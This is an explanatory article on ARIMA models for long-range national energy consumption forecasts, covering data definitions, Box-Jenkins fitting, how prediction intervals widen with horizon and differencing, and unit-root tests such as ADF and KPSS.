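# Forecasting National Energy Consumption Decades Ahead with ARIMA Models

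## National energy data, ARIMA models and forecast intervals

An ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model is a statistical model that forecasts a series of numbers using only its past values. Energy analysts fit these models to a country's yearly energy consumption, or to the share of it that one fuel supplies, and use them to forecast ten to thirty years ahead. Planners want forecasts that long because power stations, pipelines and grids take years to build and then run for decades. Each forecast gives one figure for each future year, ideally with a range around it.

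### Energy totals and shares

A country's energy consumption depends on the stage at which it is measured. Primary energy is energy in its raw form, such as the coal that enters a power station. Eurostat's *Primary energy consumption* (2021) defines a country's consumption of primary energy as its total energy demand, which includes consumption by end users, the energy sector's own use, and losses in transformation and distribution. It excludes petroleum used to make plastic. Eurostat's *Final energy consumption* (2021) defines final energy as the part that reaches households, industry, transport and other end users.

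Electricity consumption is narrower still, and it also has gross and net versions. In *Electricity Demand Analysis Using Cointegration and ARIMA Modelling*, Erdogdu (2007) converted official forecasts for Turkey from gross to net before comparing them with his own. The official projection for 2005 was 159,650 gigawatt-hours (GWh, millions of kilowatt-hours) gross, or 124,048 GWh net after subtracting the 22.3 percent that the power sector uses or loses.

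Agencies also differ in what they count as energy consumption. The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes total energy supply, which its *World Energy Balances* (2025) computes as production plus imports, minus exports and the fuel delivered to international ships and aircraft, adjusted for changes in stocks. ODYSSEE-MURE's *Primary and final energy consumption in ODYSSEE* (2020) converts this total to the European Union's primary energy consumption by adding back international aviation and subtracting non-energy uses and ambient heat. Two forecasts of "energy consumption" for the same country and year can therefore differ simply because they use different definitions.

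A fuel's share of primary energy is its quantity divided by the total, so it also depends on how statisticians count every other fuel. In *How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts*, Ritchie and Rosado (2026) give the example of a country that gets one unit of electricity each from coal, gas and solar. The coal plant burns about three units of fuel and the gas plant two, while the solar panels burn nothing and count as one. Solar therefore supplies a third of the electricity but only a sixth of the primary energy. An older convention, the substitution method, credited solar with the fossil fuel it replaced, about 2.5 units, which would raise its share of primary energy to a third. The Energy Institute, whose annual review is a standard source, has dropped that method and recalculated its whole historical series. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's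 largest source of new energy in 2025* reports that fossil fuels supply 86.2 percent of the world's primary energy under the present convention. Anyone checking an old forecast of a fuel's share against new data needs to know which convention the forecaster used.

### The yearly record

National energy data are mostly annual because of the way countries collect them. *International Energy Agency World Energy Balances, 1960-2021* describes how official bodies in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, gather figures from firms, government agencies and industry organisations and report them by questionnaire. The balances run from 1960 to 2023 for OECD countries and from 1971 to 2023 for the rest, which gives 64 and 53 yearly values. Some national records are longer. The US government's *Monthly and Annual Energy Consumption by Sector* starts in 1949, and Erdogdu had 82 yearly values for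 Turkish electricity, from 1923 to 2004. A state that became independent around 1990 has little more than thirty yearly values.

These lengths are close to the minimum that practitioners recommend. NCSS's software manual *The Box-Jenkins Method* recommends at least 50 observations, and Estima, another software firm, cites advice from the econometricians Granger and Newbold to have at least 40 to 50.

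More frequent data help less than might be expected from the number of observations. The American series has monthly values from 1973, but twelve readings a year are far more useful for describing seasonal changes than growth over decades. Interpolation helps even less. Erdogdu needed quarterly data for a separate model of prices and incomes, but consumption, population and national income were available only by year, so he drew straight lines between the yearly figures. This turned the 21 years from 1984 to 2004 into 84 observations without adding any information about consumption.

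The record also lags behind the present. The IEA's *Electricity information* (2026) has full data for non-OECD countries only up to 2023, and provisional figures for 2024. Forecasters count the horizon, h, from the last observation, so a forecast made in 2026 for 2050 has a horizon of 27 years if its data end in 2023.

### How an ARIMA model works

The autoregressive part relates each value to the values before it. Cryer and Chan illustrate this in their textbook chapter *Forecasting* with measurements of a colour property from an industrial process. They estimate that 57 percent of any deviation from the series average of 74.33 carries over to the next measurement. The last value was 67, which is 7.33 below average, so the next forecast is 74.33 − 0.57 × 7.33, or about 70.1. The second forecast is 71.9, the fifth is 73.9 and the tenth is 74.3. With average μ, carry-over φ and last value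 y, the forecast h steps ahead is μ + φʰ(y − μ). Because φ is below one, φʰ shrinks as h grows, and the forecast approaches the average.

National energy use seldom settles around a fixed average, so ARIMA includes differencing, which replaces a series with its year-to-year changes. Turkey's net electricity consumption from 2000 to 2004 was 98,296, 97,070, 102,948, 111,766 and 116,561 GWh, which gives changes of −1,226, 5,878, 8,818 and 4,795 GWh. The simplest model of such changes, the random walk with drift, treats each one as an average step, called the drift, plus a shock, the part of that year's value that the model could not predict from the past. Here the drift is 4,566 GWh, and adding it ten times to the 2004 value gives about 162,200 GWh for 2014, though four changes are far too few for a serious estimate. Differencing the changes once more gives 7,104, 2,940 and −4,023 GWh. The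 course text *ARIMA Models* notes that more than two rounds of differencing make forecasts too unstable to be useful.

The moving-average part lets a past shock affect later values directly. If consumption normally rises by 4,000 GWh a year and a harsh winter adds 1,000 GWh to this year's rise, part of that extra demand should vanish when the weather returns to normal. With a coefficient of −0.4 on the previous year's shock, the forecast rise is 4,000 − 0.4 × 1,000 = 3,600 GWh next year and 4,000 GWh the year after. The remaining 600 GWh of the shock stays in the level of consumption.

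Analysts write the combination as ARIMA(p,d,q): difference the series d times, then explain the result by its last p values and last q shocks. With one of each, the model is

Δyₜ = c + φΔyₜ₋₁ + εₜ + θεₜ₋₁

where Δyₜ is the change in year t, c a constant, εₜ that year's shock and εₜ₋₁ the shock of the year before. The constant and φ together fix the drift, which is c/(1 − φ). The standard deviation of the shocks, a measure of their typical size, is σ. At long horizons the effects of φ and θ fade, and the forecast becomes a straight line whose slope is the drift.

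A straight-line forecast adds the same number of gigawatt-hours every year, but consumption in growing economies tends to rise by a similar percentage each year, so analysts often model its logarithm. A small change in the natural logarithm is close to the percentage change in consumption. For example, Turkish consumption rose by 4.3 percent from 2003 to 2004, and its logarithm rose by 0.042. Extending the average yearly change in the logarithm from 2000 to 2004 gives a forecast of about 178,500 GWh for 2014, which is 10 percent above the straight-line forecast from the same five annual figures. By 2034 the gap is 65 percent.

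### The Box-Jenkins steps

The statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins developed a standard procedure for fitting ARIMA models. Box, Jenkins and Reinsel's *Stochastic Model Building* describes its first three steps as identification, estimation and diagnostic checking. If the model fails a check, the analyst goes back to improve it. The fourth step is forecasting. Erdogdu, an official at Turkey's energy regulator, followed all four steps with his 82 yearly values.

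Identification means choosing p, d and q. The main tool is the autocorrelation, the correlation between the series and itself some years earlier. In the Turkish data it was 0.937 at one year and faded very slowly, which usually means the series needs differencing. One round of differencing left a visible trend and a second removed it, as a formal test confirmed. Erdogdu then looked at partial autocorrelations, which measure the link between values k years apart after removing the influence of the years between. Those at lags of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 13 years stood out, and he chose an ARIMA(13,2,0) that kept only these five lags. Some of them may have stood out by chance, because he inspected 40 lags against 95 percent limits and about two of every 40 will cross such limits by chance. The 13-year lag may be one of these, since nothing obvious in electricity demand repeats after thirteen years.

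Estimation finds the coefficients that fit the data best. In the checking step, Erdogdu computed the residuals, the model's errors on past data, and found no significant correlation among them. To forecast, he set all future shocks to zero and ran the equation forward a year at a time. The forecast was 129,311 GWh for 2005 and 160,090 GWh for 2014. Growth averages 3.3 percent a year but is uneven, with a rise of 10.9 percent in the first year and a fall of 5.4 percent in the last.

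He also tested the equation by forecasting 2000 to 2004 as if the present year were 1999, and his forecasts were off by 2.2 percent on average. This result supports the equation less than it seems to, because he had estimated the coefficients on data that included those five years. His table of forecasts gives no ranges around them.

Software can now do much of this work. It can choose d by a formal test and then search for the p and q with the best score. The score rewards a close fit and penalises extra coefficients.

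### The case for and against using only the past

ARIMA is attractive in practice because it needs only past values of the series it forecasts. To forecast energy use in 2045, a model based on income and prices needs values of both for that year, and a model of total demand also needs population. Errors in those inputs carry into the forecast. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, gives this as part of the reason that forecasts from several variables need not be more accurate than forecasts from one, contrary to many people's intuition.

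Erdogdu also chose ARIMA because he had estimated that Turkish demand responds only weakly to price and income, and concluded that it was better to "let the demand data speak for itself". In his preferred model, a 1 percent rise in income increases electricity use per person by only 0.06 percent at first and by 0.41 percent in the long run.

This reason is less convincing for a forecast decades ahead. At the long-run rate, a doubling of income raises demand per person by about a third (Erdogdu says 41 percent because he multiplies without compounding), roughly as much as the total growth he forecast for 2004 to 2014. The estimate is also uncertain. An earlier version of his model, which he rejected on statistical grounds, gave a long-run response of 1.09 percent for each 1 percent rise in income, and the older studies he reviews typically found about 1 percent or slightly more.

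Critics can argue that the drift in an ARIMA model averages the past effects of income, prices and population, so it stays right only while they keep changing as they did. Erdogdu concedes much of this. He names the repetition of existing trends as the main assumption of ARIMA and asks for further work with more variables and separate sectors. Chatfield mentions the 1973 oil crisis as a case where many economic series shifted suddenly. Policy is perhaps the clearest gap, because a law to close coal plants by a fixed date gives information about future coal use that no record of past use contains. A planner can also use a model with explicit drivers to estimate what happens if income grows more slowly, which is not possible with an ARIMA model of consumption alone.

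The value of adding drivers such as income to the model depends largely on how well those drivers can be forecast. If the income figure for 2045 simply extends past growth, the larger model is also extrapolating, only indirectly. Where a law or a demographic trend gives real advance knowledge, omitting it makes the forecast less accurate, especially over longer periods.

### Prediction intervals and confidence intervals

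A prediction interval, in Chatfield's usage, is a range meant to contain a future value with a stated probability, whereas a confidence interval is a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the true average or drift.

Cryer and Chan's colour series shows the difference between a confidence interval and a prediction interval. The estimated average is 74.33, with a standard error (the typical size of the estimation error) of 1.92. Because 95 percent of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average is 74.33 ± 1.96 × 1.92, or 70.6 to 78.1. The forecast for the next measurement is 70.1 and σ is about 5, so the 95 percent prediction interval is 70.1 ± 1.96 × 5, or roughly 60 to 80. Enough data would shrink the confidence interval almost to a point, but the prediction interval would stay about 20 units wide because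 the next shock cannot be predicted from past data. Prediction intervals for longer horizons are even wider.

Energy papers often label prediction intervals "95% confidence interval", probably because their authors take the label from textbooks and software. Chatfield notes that a well-known textbook by Granger and Newbold uses it for forecasts. SAS's documentation page *Forecasting Step* calls the limits around a forecast "confidence limits" and then defines them as limits for a parameter. Minitab's *Types of confidence intervals used for prediction* lists the prediction interval as one type of confidence interval. The wrong name does no harm if the calculation is right, but a reader still has to check, because a confidence interval for the average path of consumption would be much too narrow as a range for consumption in a given year.

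According to freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016), the standard prediction interval for a time series usually accounts only for future shocks. It leaves out uncertainty about the coefficients, which is what a confidence interval measures.

Taking logarithms makes the interval extend further above the forecast than below it. Chatfield notes that yearly economic series with steady growth tend to have lopsided errors, with the large ones on the high side, and that taking logarithms usually evens them out. The analyst then computes the interval in logarithms and converts both ends back. If the interval around the 178,500 GWh forecast for 2014 is 0.2 either way in logarithms, it runs from about 146,100 to 218,000 GWh, which is 32,400 below the forecast and 39,500 above it. The converted interval keeps its 95 percent probability,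 but the converted point forecast is somewhat below the average of the possible outcomes. Chatfield observes that forecasters rarely correct for this.

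## How the interval widens with the horizon

The width of a prediction interval depends on how large the shocks are and how long their effects last. The standard calculation assumes the model's coefficients are known exactly. Box, Jenkins and Reinsel make this assumption in *Forecasting* but warn that errors in the coefficients can seriously affect forecasts when there are few data points, as there are in national energy records.

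A hypothetical country used 100 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 100,000 GWh, of electricity last year. Its consumption grows by an average of 2 percent a year, and its yearly shocks have a standard deviation, σ, of 3 percent. The analyst models the natural logarithm of consumption, so average growth is 0.02 and σ is 0.03. The central forecast is 102 TWh after one year, 122 TWh after ten and 182 TWh after thirty.

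### Adding up future shocks

Suppose the last observation is for year t and the forecast is for year t + h. Consumption in that year will depend on what happened up to year t, which the forecast already takes into account, and on the shocks of the following h years, which the forecast sets to zero. The forecast error therefore consists entirely of those h shocks. Each one counts according to its remaining effect in year t + h. If ψⱼ (psi) is the effect of a one-unit shock on the series j years later, the error is

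εₜ₊ₕ + ψ₁εₜ₊ₕ₋₁ + ψ₂εₜ₊ₕ₋₂ + … + ψₕ₋₁εₜ₊₁

The next step uses the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Multiplying a shock by ψ multiplies its variance by ψ², and the variances of independent shocks add up. The variance of the forecast error is therefore

σ²(1 + ψ₁² + ψ₂² + … + ψₕ₋₁²)

If the shocks follow a normal distribution, the 95 percent prediction interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. Two independent shocks that each have a standard deviation of 3 percent have a combined standard deviation of 4.2 percent instead of 6 percent, because their variances add and a high year often partly offsets a low one.

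The same weights determine how much a forecast changes when new data arrive. The new forecast for each later year is the old forecast plus the latest one-step error times that year's weight (Hitchcock, *Prediction Limits*). In Cryer and Chan's colour series, where 57 percent of a deviation carries over to the next measurement, the forecast for the next measurement was 70.1. If the measurement turns out to be 65, the forecast for the one after it falls by 0.57 × 5.1, from 71.9 to 69.0. A model whose 30-year forecast changes a lot with each new year of data therefore also has a wide 30-year interval.

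### A series that returns to its trend

Suppose first that consumption follows a fixed growth line, and 80 percent of any deviation from the line carries over to the next year. A shock that raises consumption by 3 percent leaves it 2.4 percent higher a year later, 1.9 percent after two years and 0.3 percent after ten. Each year's effect is the original shock multiplied by a weight, and the weights are 1, φ, φ², φ³ and so on, with φ = 0.8.

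*Forecasting with Box-Jenkins Models* builds up the variance one year at a time. The one-year error is a single shock, with variance σ². The two-year error is the second year's shock plus φ times the first year's, with variance σ²(1 + φ²), or 1.64σ². Each further year adds a smaller term, and the sum over h years is

σ²(1 − φ²ʰ)/(1 − φ²)

As h grows, φ²ʰ shrinks towards zero and the forecast variance rises towards an upper limit of σ²/(1 − φ²), which is the ordinary variance of the series around its trend.

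For the invented country, the limit is 2.78σ², which corresponds to a standard deviation of 5 percent. The standard deviation is already 4.97 percent at ten years, so the ten-year and thirty-year intervals are nearly the same. Both extend about 0.098 on either side of the forecast in logarithms, which converts to a range of 0.91 to 1.10 times the central forecast. If last year's consumption was exactly on the trend line, the range for year 30 is 165 to 201 TWh.

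The limit depends heavily on φ. At φ = 0.95 the standard deviation levels off at 9.6 percent instead of 5, and the thirty-year interval is 0.83 to 1.20 times the central forecast. At φ = 0 deviations disappear within a year, and the interval is equally wide at every horizon. *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals of Deterministic Trend Models* reports that most economists consider such constant-width intervals too optimistic, because outcomes fall outside them much more than 5 percent of the time, especially at long horizons. Its evidence is the economists' practical experience, and it gives no tally of past forecasts.

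### A random walk with drift

In a random walk with drift, consumption has no tendency to return to an earlier trend line after a shock. A shock of 3 percent leaves consumption 3 percent higher in every later year, so every shock has a weight of one. The forecast error at horizon h is the sum of h shocks, so its variance is hσ².

The standard deviation is therefore σ√h, which Nau (2014), in *Notes on the random walk model*, calls the "square root of time" rule. In logarithms, a four-year interval is twice as wide as a one-year interval, and a thirty-year interval is about 5.5 times as wide. For the invented country, the interval runs from 0.94 to 1.06 times the central forecast after one year, from 0.83 to 1.20 times after ten years, and from 0.72 to 1.38 times, or 132 to 251 TWh, after thirty years.

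It can be hard to tell from a few years of data which of these two patterns a series follows, but their long-range intervals differ greatly. *The Stark Difference* includes two simulated series of 100 values each, with the same average slope and the same shock size of 2 units. In one, the values scatter closely around a fixed line. The other is a random walk, which wanders away from its line and crosses it only occasionally. One step ahead, the interval is plus or minus 3.9 units for both. At 25 steps, it is still plus or minus 3.9 units for the fixed trend, but plus or minus 19.6 for the random walk.

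The range for the average growth rate narrows with the horizon, even as the range for the level of consumption widens. Expected growth accumulates in proportion to h, while the interval widens only in proportion to √h, so in the example the lower limit is above today's 100 TWh from the ninth year onward. The thirty-year range corresponds to average growth of between 0.9 and 3.1 percent a year. That precision depends on knowing the drift exactly, which a short record does not allow.

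Under the square-root rule, the width at any given horizon depends only on σ, so an error in σ makes every interval too wide or too narrow by the same proportion. Nau illustrates this with the daily exchange rate between the dollar and the euro. Using data from 1999 to August 2009, he gets a 95 percent interval of 1.350 to 1.486 for the rate four weeks later. Using only the data from January 2008 onward, a more volatile period, he gets 1.306 to 1.530, about 65 percent wider. An energy analyst must similarly decide whether to include the oil shocks of the 1970s in the data.

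### Growth that carries over from year to year

In a random walk, each year's growth is independent of the last, but growth in energy consumption often is not. An economic boom can last several years, for example, and part of the extra demand from a harsh winter disappears the next year. These effects change how much of a shock remains in the level of consumption, and therefore the long-run variance.

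In an ARIMA(1,1,0) model with φ = 0.3, 30 percent of any deviation from average growth carries over to the next year. A shock of 3 percent is followed by 0.9 percent of extra growth in the second year, 0.27 percent in the third and so on. Cryer and Chan give the weights as (1 − φʲ⁺¹)/(1 − φ), which here are 1, 1.3, 1.39 and eventually 1.43. At long horizons, each additional year adds σ²/(1 − φ)² to the variance, about twice as much as in the random walk. The thirty-year interval widens to 0.63–1.57 times the central forecast.

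If φ is −0.3, so that years of high growth tend to precede years of low growth, only 77 percent of a shock remains in the long run, and the thirty-year interval is 0.78 to 1.28. A moving-average term can have the same effect. With a coefficient of −0.4 on the previous year's shock, as in the harsh-winter example, 60 percent of each shock stays in the level. The variance is σ²[1 + 0.36(h − 1)], and the thirty-year interval is 0.82 to 1.22.

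In an ARIMA(1,1,1) model, a one-unit shock has a permanent effect of (1 + θ)/(1 − φ), and at long horizons the forecast variance grows each year by σ² times the square of this number. Modest coefficients can therefore change the width of a long-range interval considerably. With φ = 0.3 and θ = 0, last year's growth explains only 9 percent of the variation in this year's growth, and an analyst might reasonably ignore it in a one-year forecast. But ignoring it over thirty years, by multiplying the standard deviation of yearly growth by √30, makes the interval for the logarithm of consumption about a quarter too narrow.

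Correlated growth also shifts the central forecast slightly. If consumption grew by 5 percent last year against an average of 2 percent, the forecast with φ = 0.3 is 2.9 percent growth this year and 2.3 percent next year. *Forecasting with Box-Jenkins Models* shows that the path then runs parallel to the random-walk forecast, at a distance of φ/(1 − φ) times the latest deviation from average growth. Here it ends up 1.3 percent higher.

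### Differencing twice

An ARIMA(0,2,0) model applies the random walk to the growth rate itself. If growth is one percentage point higher than forecast this year, the forecast growth rate for every later year also rises by one point. Consumption is then 1 percent higher this year, 2 percent higher next year and 30 percent higher by the thirtieth year (in logarithms). The weights are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to h, and the variance is

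σ²(1² + 2² + … + h²) = σ²h(h + 1)(2h + 1)/6

The forecast-error variance is σ² at one year, 385σ² at ten years and 9,455σ² at thirty. At long horizons, doubling the horizon makes the interval about 2.8 times as wide on the log scale, compared with 1.4 times for the random walk.

With σ = 3 percent, the thirty-year range would run from about 1/300 of the central forecast to 300 times it. Even with σ = 1 percent, it runs from 0.15 to 6.7 times the central forecast, or from 27 to 1,225 TWh. Over the thirty years, consumption would have to fall by an average of about 4 percent a year to reach the lower limit, or rise by nearly 9 percent a year to reach the upper one.

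For the invented country, the 95 percent intervals are as follows, as multiples of the central forecast:

| Pattern | σ | 1 year | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to trend, φ = 0.8 | 3% | 0.94–1.06 | 0.91–1.10 | 0.91–1.10 |
| Random walk with drift | 3% | 0.94–1.06 | 0.83–1.20 | 0.72–1.38 |
| Growth carries over, φ = 0.3 | 3% | 0.94–1.06 | 0.77–1.29 | 0.63–1.57 |
| Twice-differenced | 1% | 0.98–1.02 | 0.68–1.47 | 0.15–6.7 |

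The twice-differenced model has the narrowest interval at one year because its shocks are a third as large as those of the random walk, but its interval is the wider of the two from the fifth year onward. A small one-year error is therefore little help in judging how wide a model's interval will be decades ahead.

Most twice-differenced models also have moving-average terms, which can make the interval widen much more slowly. SAS's *Forecasting Process Details* gives the weights for an ARIMA(0,2,2) model, which is equivalent to a popular method that updates an estimated level and growth rate with every observation. The weight on a shock from j years earlier is α + jαγ, where α is the share of a shock that goes into the level and αγ the share that goes into the growth rate. With α = 1, γ = 1 gives the weights 1, 2, 3 and so on, and γ = 0 gives the random walk. With α still at 1, γ = 0.2 and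 σ = 1 percent give a thirty-year interval of 0.63 to 1.58 times the central forecast.

Halkos and Kevork (2008), in *Testing for a unit root under the alternative hypothesis of ARIMA (0,2,1)*, show that differencing a random walk twice, once more than it needs, produces an ARIMA(0,2,1) model with θ = −1, because the second differences equal each year's shock minus the previous year's. If the analyst includes the moving-average term and estimates it correctly, the weights on the shocks are all one again and the extra differencing does no harm to the interval. If the analyst leaves the term out, the interval becomes far too wide. The standard deviation of the second differences is √2 times σ, so a random walk with shocks of 3 percent would appear to be an ARIMA(0,2,0) with shocks of 4.2 percent. At thirty years, its upper limit would be more than 3,000 times the central forecast, instead of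 the correct 1.38 times.

Actual forecast errors can show a similar difference. *Fitting State-space Model for Long-term Prediction of the Log-likelihood* (2022) compared two models of maximum temperatures, one with a random-walk trend and one with a smoother, twice-differenced trend. The random-walk model had smaller errors one step ahead, and its error variance grew less with the horizon. Temperatures do not grow persistently the way energy use does in a developing economy, so this result does not establish which model suits energy data.

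Erdogdu's equation for Turkish electricity has d = 2 and no moving-average terms. Its five autoregressive coefficients change the scale of the variance, but at long horizons the interval would still widen much faster than √h. His ten-year forecast is given without ranges, which is a more serious omission than it would be for a random walk.

### How d and the constant shape the central forecast

The value of d and the presence or absence of a constant term also determine the long-run path of the central forecast. *Non-seasonal ARIMA models* lists six combinations, and R-bloggers' *Constants and ARIMA models in R* adds which data fix the level and slope in each:

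| d | No constant | With a constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes to zero | Goes to the average of the series |
| 1 | Flat, at a level that depends on the last few observations | Straight line, with slope equal to the average past change |
| 2 | Straight line, with level and slope that depend on the last few observations | Quadratic curve |

If the logarithm of consumption follows a quadratic curve, the percentage growth rate keeps rising or falling. If the constant in a twice-differenced model adds 0.1 percentage point to growth each year, the invented country's growth rate rises from 2 to 5 percent over thirty years. Its central forecast for year 30 is then 290 TWh instead of 182.

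With d = 1, the constant moves the whole interval up or down without changing its width in logarithms. Without a constant, the random-walk forecast for the invented country stays at 100 TWh, with a thirty-year range of 72 to 138 TWh. With the 2 percent drift, the same shocks give a range of 132 to 251 TWh, which barely overlaps the first. Cryer and Chan advise analysts to include the constant only when the average change clearly differs from zero. In Nau's exchange-rate data, the average daily change is only 0.6 times its standard error, so he leaves the drift out. Energy consumption in a growing economy will often meet the condition easily. If fifty yearly changes average 2 percent, with independent shocks of 3 percent, the average is nearly five times its standard error.

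Software sometimes makes this decision for the analyst. Hitchcock notes that the arima function in one R package does not allow a constant when d is above zero, while the sarima function includes one by default. Two analysts who fit a once-differenced model to the same data could therefore publish different forecasts, one flat and one rising, only because they used different functions.

With d = 2 and no constant, the slope of the forecast depends on recent data, and in the simplest version, ARIMA(0,2,0), it equals the last observed change. Turkey's net consumption fell by 1,226 GWh in 2001, so this model would then have forecast the same fall every year, reaching 93,392 GWh in 2004. Actual consumption in 2004 was 116,561 GWh, 25 percent higher. After consumption rose by 5,878 GWh in 2002, the same model would have forecast a rise of that size every year. Twice-differenced models have wide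 intervals because their forecasts can change this much from one year to the next.

### Converting logarithms to energy units

Intervals computed in logarithms become lopsided when converted to TWh. In the random-walk example, the thirty-year limits are the central forecast divided and multiplied by 1.38, which puts them 50 TWh below and 69 TWh above it. After one year the distances are 5.8 and 6.2 TWh, so the interval is almost symmetric.

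The interval becomes more asymmetric as it widens, and the horizon affects the asymmetry only through the width. For the series that returns to its trend, the thirty-year limits are 17 TWh below and 19 TWh above the forecast. For the twice-differenced series, they are 155 TWh below and 1,043 TWh above. A symmetric interval that wide would include negative consumption. Taking logarithms prevents this because the lower limit is then the forecast divided by a positive factor, which is always above zero.

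The same forecast can look cautious or extreme depending on the chart's scale. Nau plots a ten-year random-walk forecast of the S&P 500, an American share index, first in logarithms and then in index points. He finds the limits "almost conservative" on the logarithmic chart, given the index's past movements, but calls the result "rather dramatic" on the second chart, although only the vertical scale has changed. Published energy charts usually show ordinary units, so a long-range interval can look lopsided or exaggerated even when it is calculated correctly.

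The gap between the converted forecast and the average outcome also grows as the interval widens. The converted forecast is the median, which consumption is equally likely to exceed or fall below. Cryer and Chan show that, with normal shocks, the average equals the median multiplied by e raised to half the forecast variance. For the random walk at thirty years, the variance is 0.027, so the average is about 185 TWh, 1.4 percent above the median of 182 TWh. For the twice-differenced model with σ = 1 percent, the average is 292 TWh, 60 percent above the median.

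Either the median or the mean can be a reasonable central forecast. The median gives the smallest average absolute error, and the mean gives the smallest average squared error, which gives more weight to large misses. A planner who adds up forecasts for several regions should use the means, because the regional means sum to the mean of the total, which is not generally true of medians.

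## Whether shocks to energy use are permanent

For the invented country, the thirty-year forecast interval is more than three times as wide in logarithms if shocks are permanent as if they fade within a few years. The analyst has to decide between these two patterns when choosing d, the number of times to difference the series. Statistical tests exist for this decision, but they are often inconclusive on a few decades of annual data.

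### Fixed and wandering trends

Both patterns fit into one pair of equations, where yₜ is the logarithm of consumption in year t:

yₜ = a + bt + uₜ

uₜ = φuₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here a + bt is a straight line that rises by b each year, and uₜ is the deviation of consumption from that line. If φ is between zero and one, deviations tend to shrink over time and consumption returns toward the line. Economists call such a series trend-stationary because its trend is fixed. If φ equals one, deviations have no tendency to shrink, and the series is a random walk with drift b. Its trend is not fixed, because each shock moves the whole future path up or down. Such a series has a unit root, and *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains that this means shocks permanently affect the level of the series but not its rate of change.

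If consumption follows a fixed trend and a recession pushes it 6 percent below that trend, it later returns to the old path. With a unit root, growth returns to its usual rate, but consumption stays 6 percent below the old path. Either outcome is plausible. Factories idled by a recession may reopen, or they may close for good. After an oil crisis, people may go back to their old habits, or they may keep the smaller cars and insulation they bought when prices were high.

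A good fit to a straight line does not show that the trend is fixed, because a random walk with drift can also rise fairly steadily. Erdogdu repeats Granger and Newbold's rule of thumb that a regression is suspect if its R² is larger than its Durbin-Watson statistic. R² is the share of the variation that the regression explains, and the Durbin-Watson statistic is roughly 2 × (1 − the correlation between successive deviations). A line that explains 95 percent of the variation in consumption, with a correlation of 0.9 between successive deviations, fails the check because its Durbin-Watson statistic is only about 0.2.

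### The augmented Dickey-Fuller test

The most common formal test is the augmented Dickey-Fuller (ADF) test. Its null hypothesis, the assumption that the analyst keeps unless the data contradict it, is that the series has a unit root. The analyst estimates a regression for the yearly change:

Δyₜ = α + βt + γyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

The coefficient γ equals φ − 1. With a unit root, γ is zero, so last year's level of consumption does not help predict this year's change. With a fixed trend, γ is negative, because consumption tends to grow more slowly than usual when it is above the trend and faster when it is below. The "augmented" version adds the changes from several earlier years to the regression, so growth that carries over from year to year does not distort the result.

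The analyst then divides the estimate of γ by its standard error. With a trend and 50 observations, the ratio must be below about −3.5 to reject the null hypothesis at the 5 percent level, according to limits Dickey and Fuller computed for this test. The limit for an ordinary regression, about −1.7, is too lenient here because a fitted line always runs through the middle of the data, so even a random walk appears to return to it.

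With a short record, the ratio will often fail to reach this limit even if the trend is fixed. With φ = 0.8 and 50 observations, γ is −0.2 and its standard error is roughly 0.085. Even if the estimate were exactly right, the ratio would be −2.4, and the analyst would not reject the unit root.

The extra terms in the augmented version add to the problem. Arltová and Fedorová (2016), in *Selection of Unit Root Test on the Basis of Length*, note that too few of them leave correlation in the errors, while too many weaken the test. They cite a rule that sets the maximum at 12 × (T/100)^¼, where T is the number of observations. For 25 observations, the rule allows up to eight earlier changes, and using all eight would mean estimating 11 coefficients from 16 usable observations.

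### How often the test detects a fixed trend

The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when that hypothesis is false. To measure it, Arltová and Fedorová simulated 3,000 series that return to their average for each of 99 values of φ, from 0.01 to 0.99. With 25 observations, the ADF test rejected the unit root at most about 70 percent of the time, even when φ was so low that almost nothing carried over from one observation to the next. When φ was above 0.3, it failed to reject the unit root more than half the time. It nearly always rejected the unit root with 50 observations if φ was below 0.2, and with 100 observations if φ was no higher than 0.6. The effects of a recession or a price shock on energy use probably last longer than these values imply. The simulated series also had no trend, and Arltová and Fedorová note that including one in the regression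 lowers the test's power.

A better test can help only up to a point. Elliott, Rothenberg and Stock (1996), in *Efficient Tests for an Autoregressive Unit Root*, derived an upper limit on the power of unit-root tests in large samples. For tests at the 5 percent level on a series with a linear trend, the limit is 50 percent when T × (1 − φ) equals 13.5. This gives the number of years of data that even the best test needs for an even chance of detecting a fixed trend:

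| φ | Years for half of a shock to fade | Years of data for 50 percent power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 68 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 135 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 270 |

If a shock takes six or seven years to fade by half, even the IEA's longest records, with 64 yearly values, are less than half as long as needed. Much of this shortfall comes from including a trend. Without one, the critical value of T × (1 − φ) is 7 instead of 13.5, so about half as many years would be enough.

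Elliott and colleagues also proposed a modified Dickey-Fuller test that estimates the trend differently and comes close to their limit in large samples. In Arltová and Fedorová's simulations, however, its power stayed below 40 percent with only 25 observations, and it rejected true unit roots 10 percent of the time instead of the intended 5.

### A test with the opposite null hypothesis

The null hypothesis of the KPSS test is that the trend is fixed. The test treats the series as the sum of a straight line, a random walk and a temporary error. Under the null hypothesis, the random walk has no shocks and so never moves.

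The analyst fits a line, takes each year's deviation from it and keeps a running total Sₜ of these deviations. If consumption crosses the line often, positive and negative deviations cancel and the running total stays small. If consumption wanders, it spends many years on one side and the total becomes large. The test statistic is

(S₁² + S₂² + … + S_T²)/(T²ω²)

where ω² is the variance of the deviations, adjusted for the correlation between nearby years. With a linear trend, the analyst rejects the fixed trend at the 5 percent level if the statistic is above 0.146.

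The adjustment is difficult because deviations that fade slowly also stay on one side of the line for years. The analyst has to allow for correlation over many years to avoid rejecting a fixed trend by mistake, but in a short record this also keeps the test from detecting a real random walk, because it makes ω² large and the statistic small. Arltová and Fedorová found that the test falsely rejected a fixed trend at the intended 5 percent rate only when φ was below about 0.2, and that the rate rose quickly above that. They recommend using it only alongside other tests.

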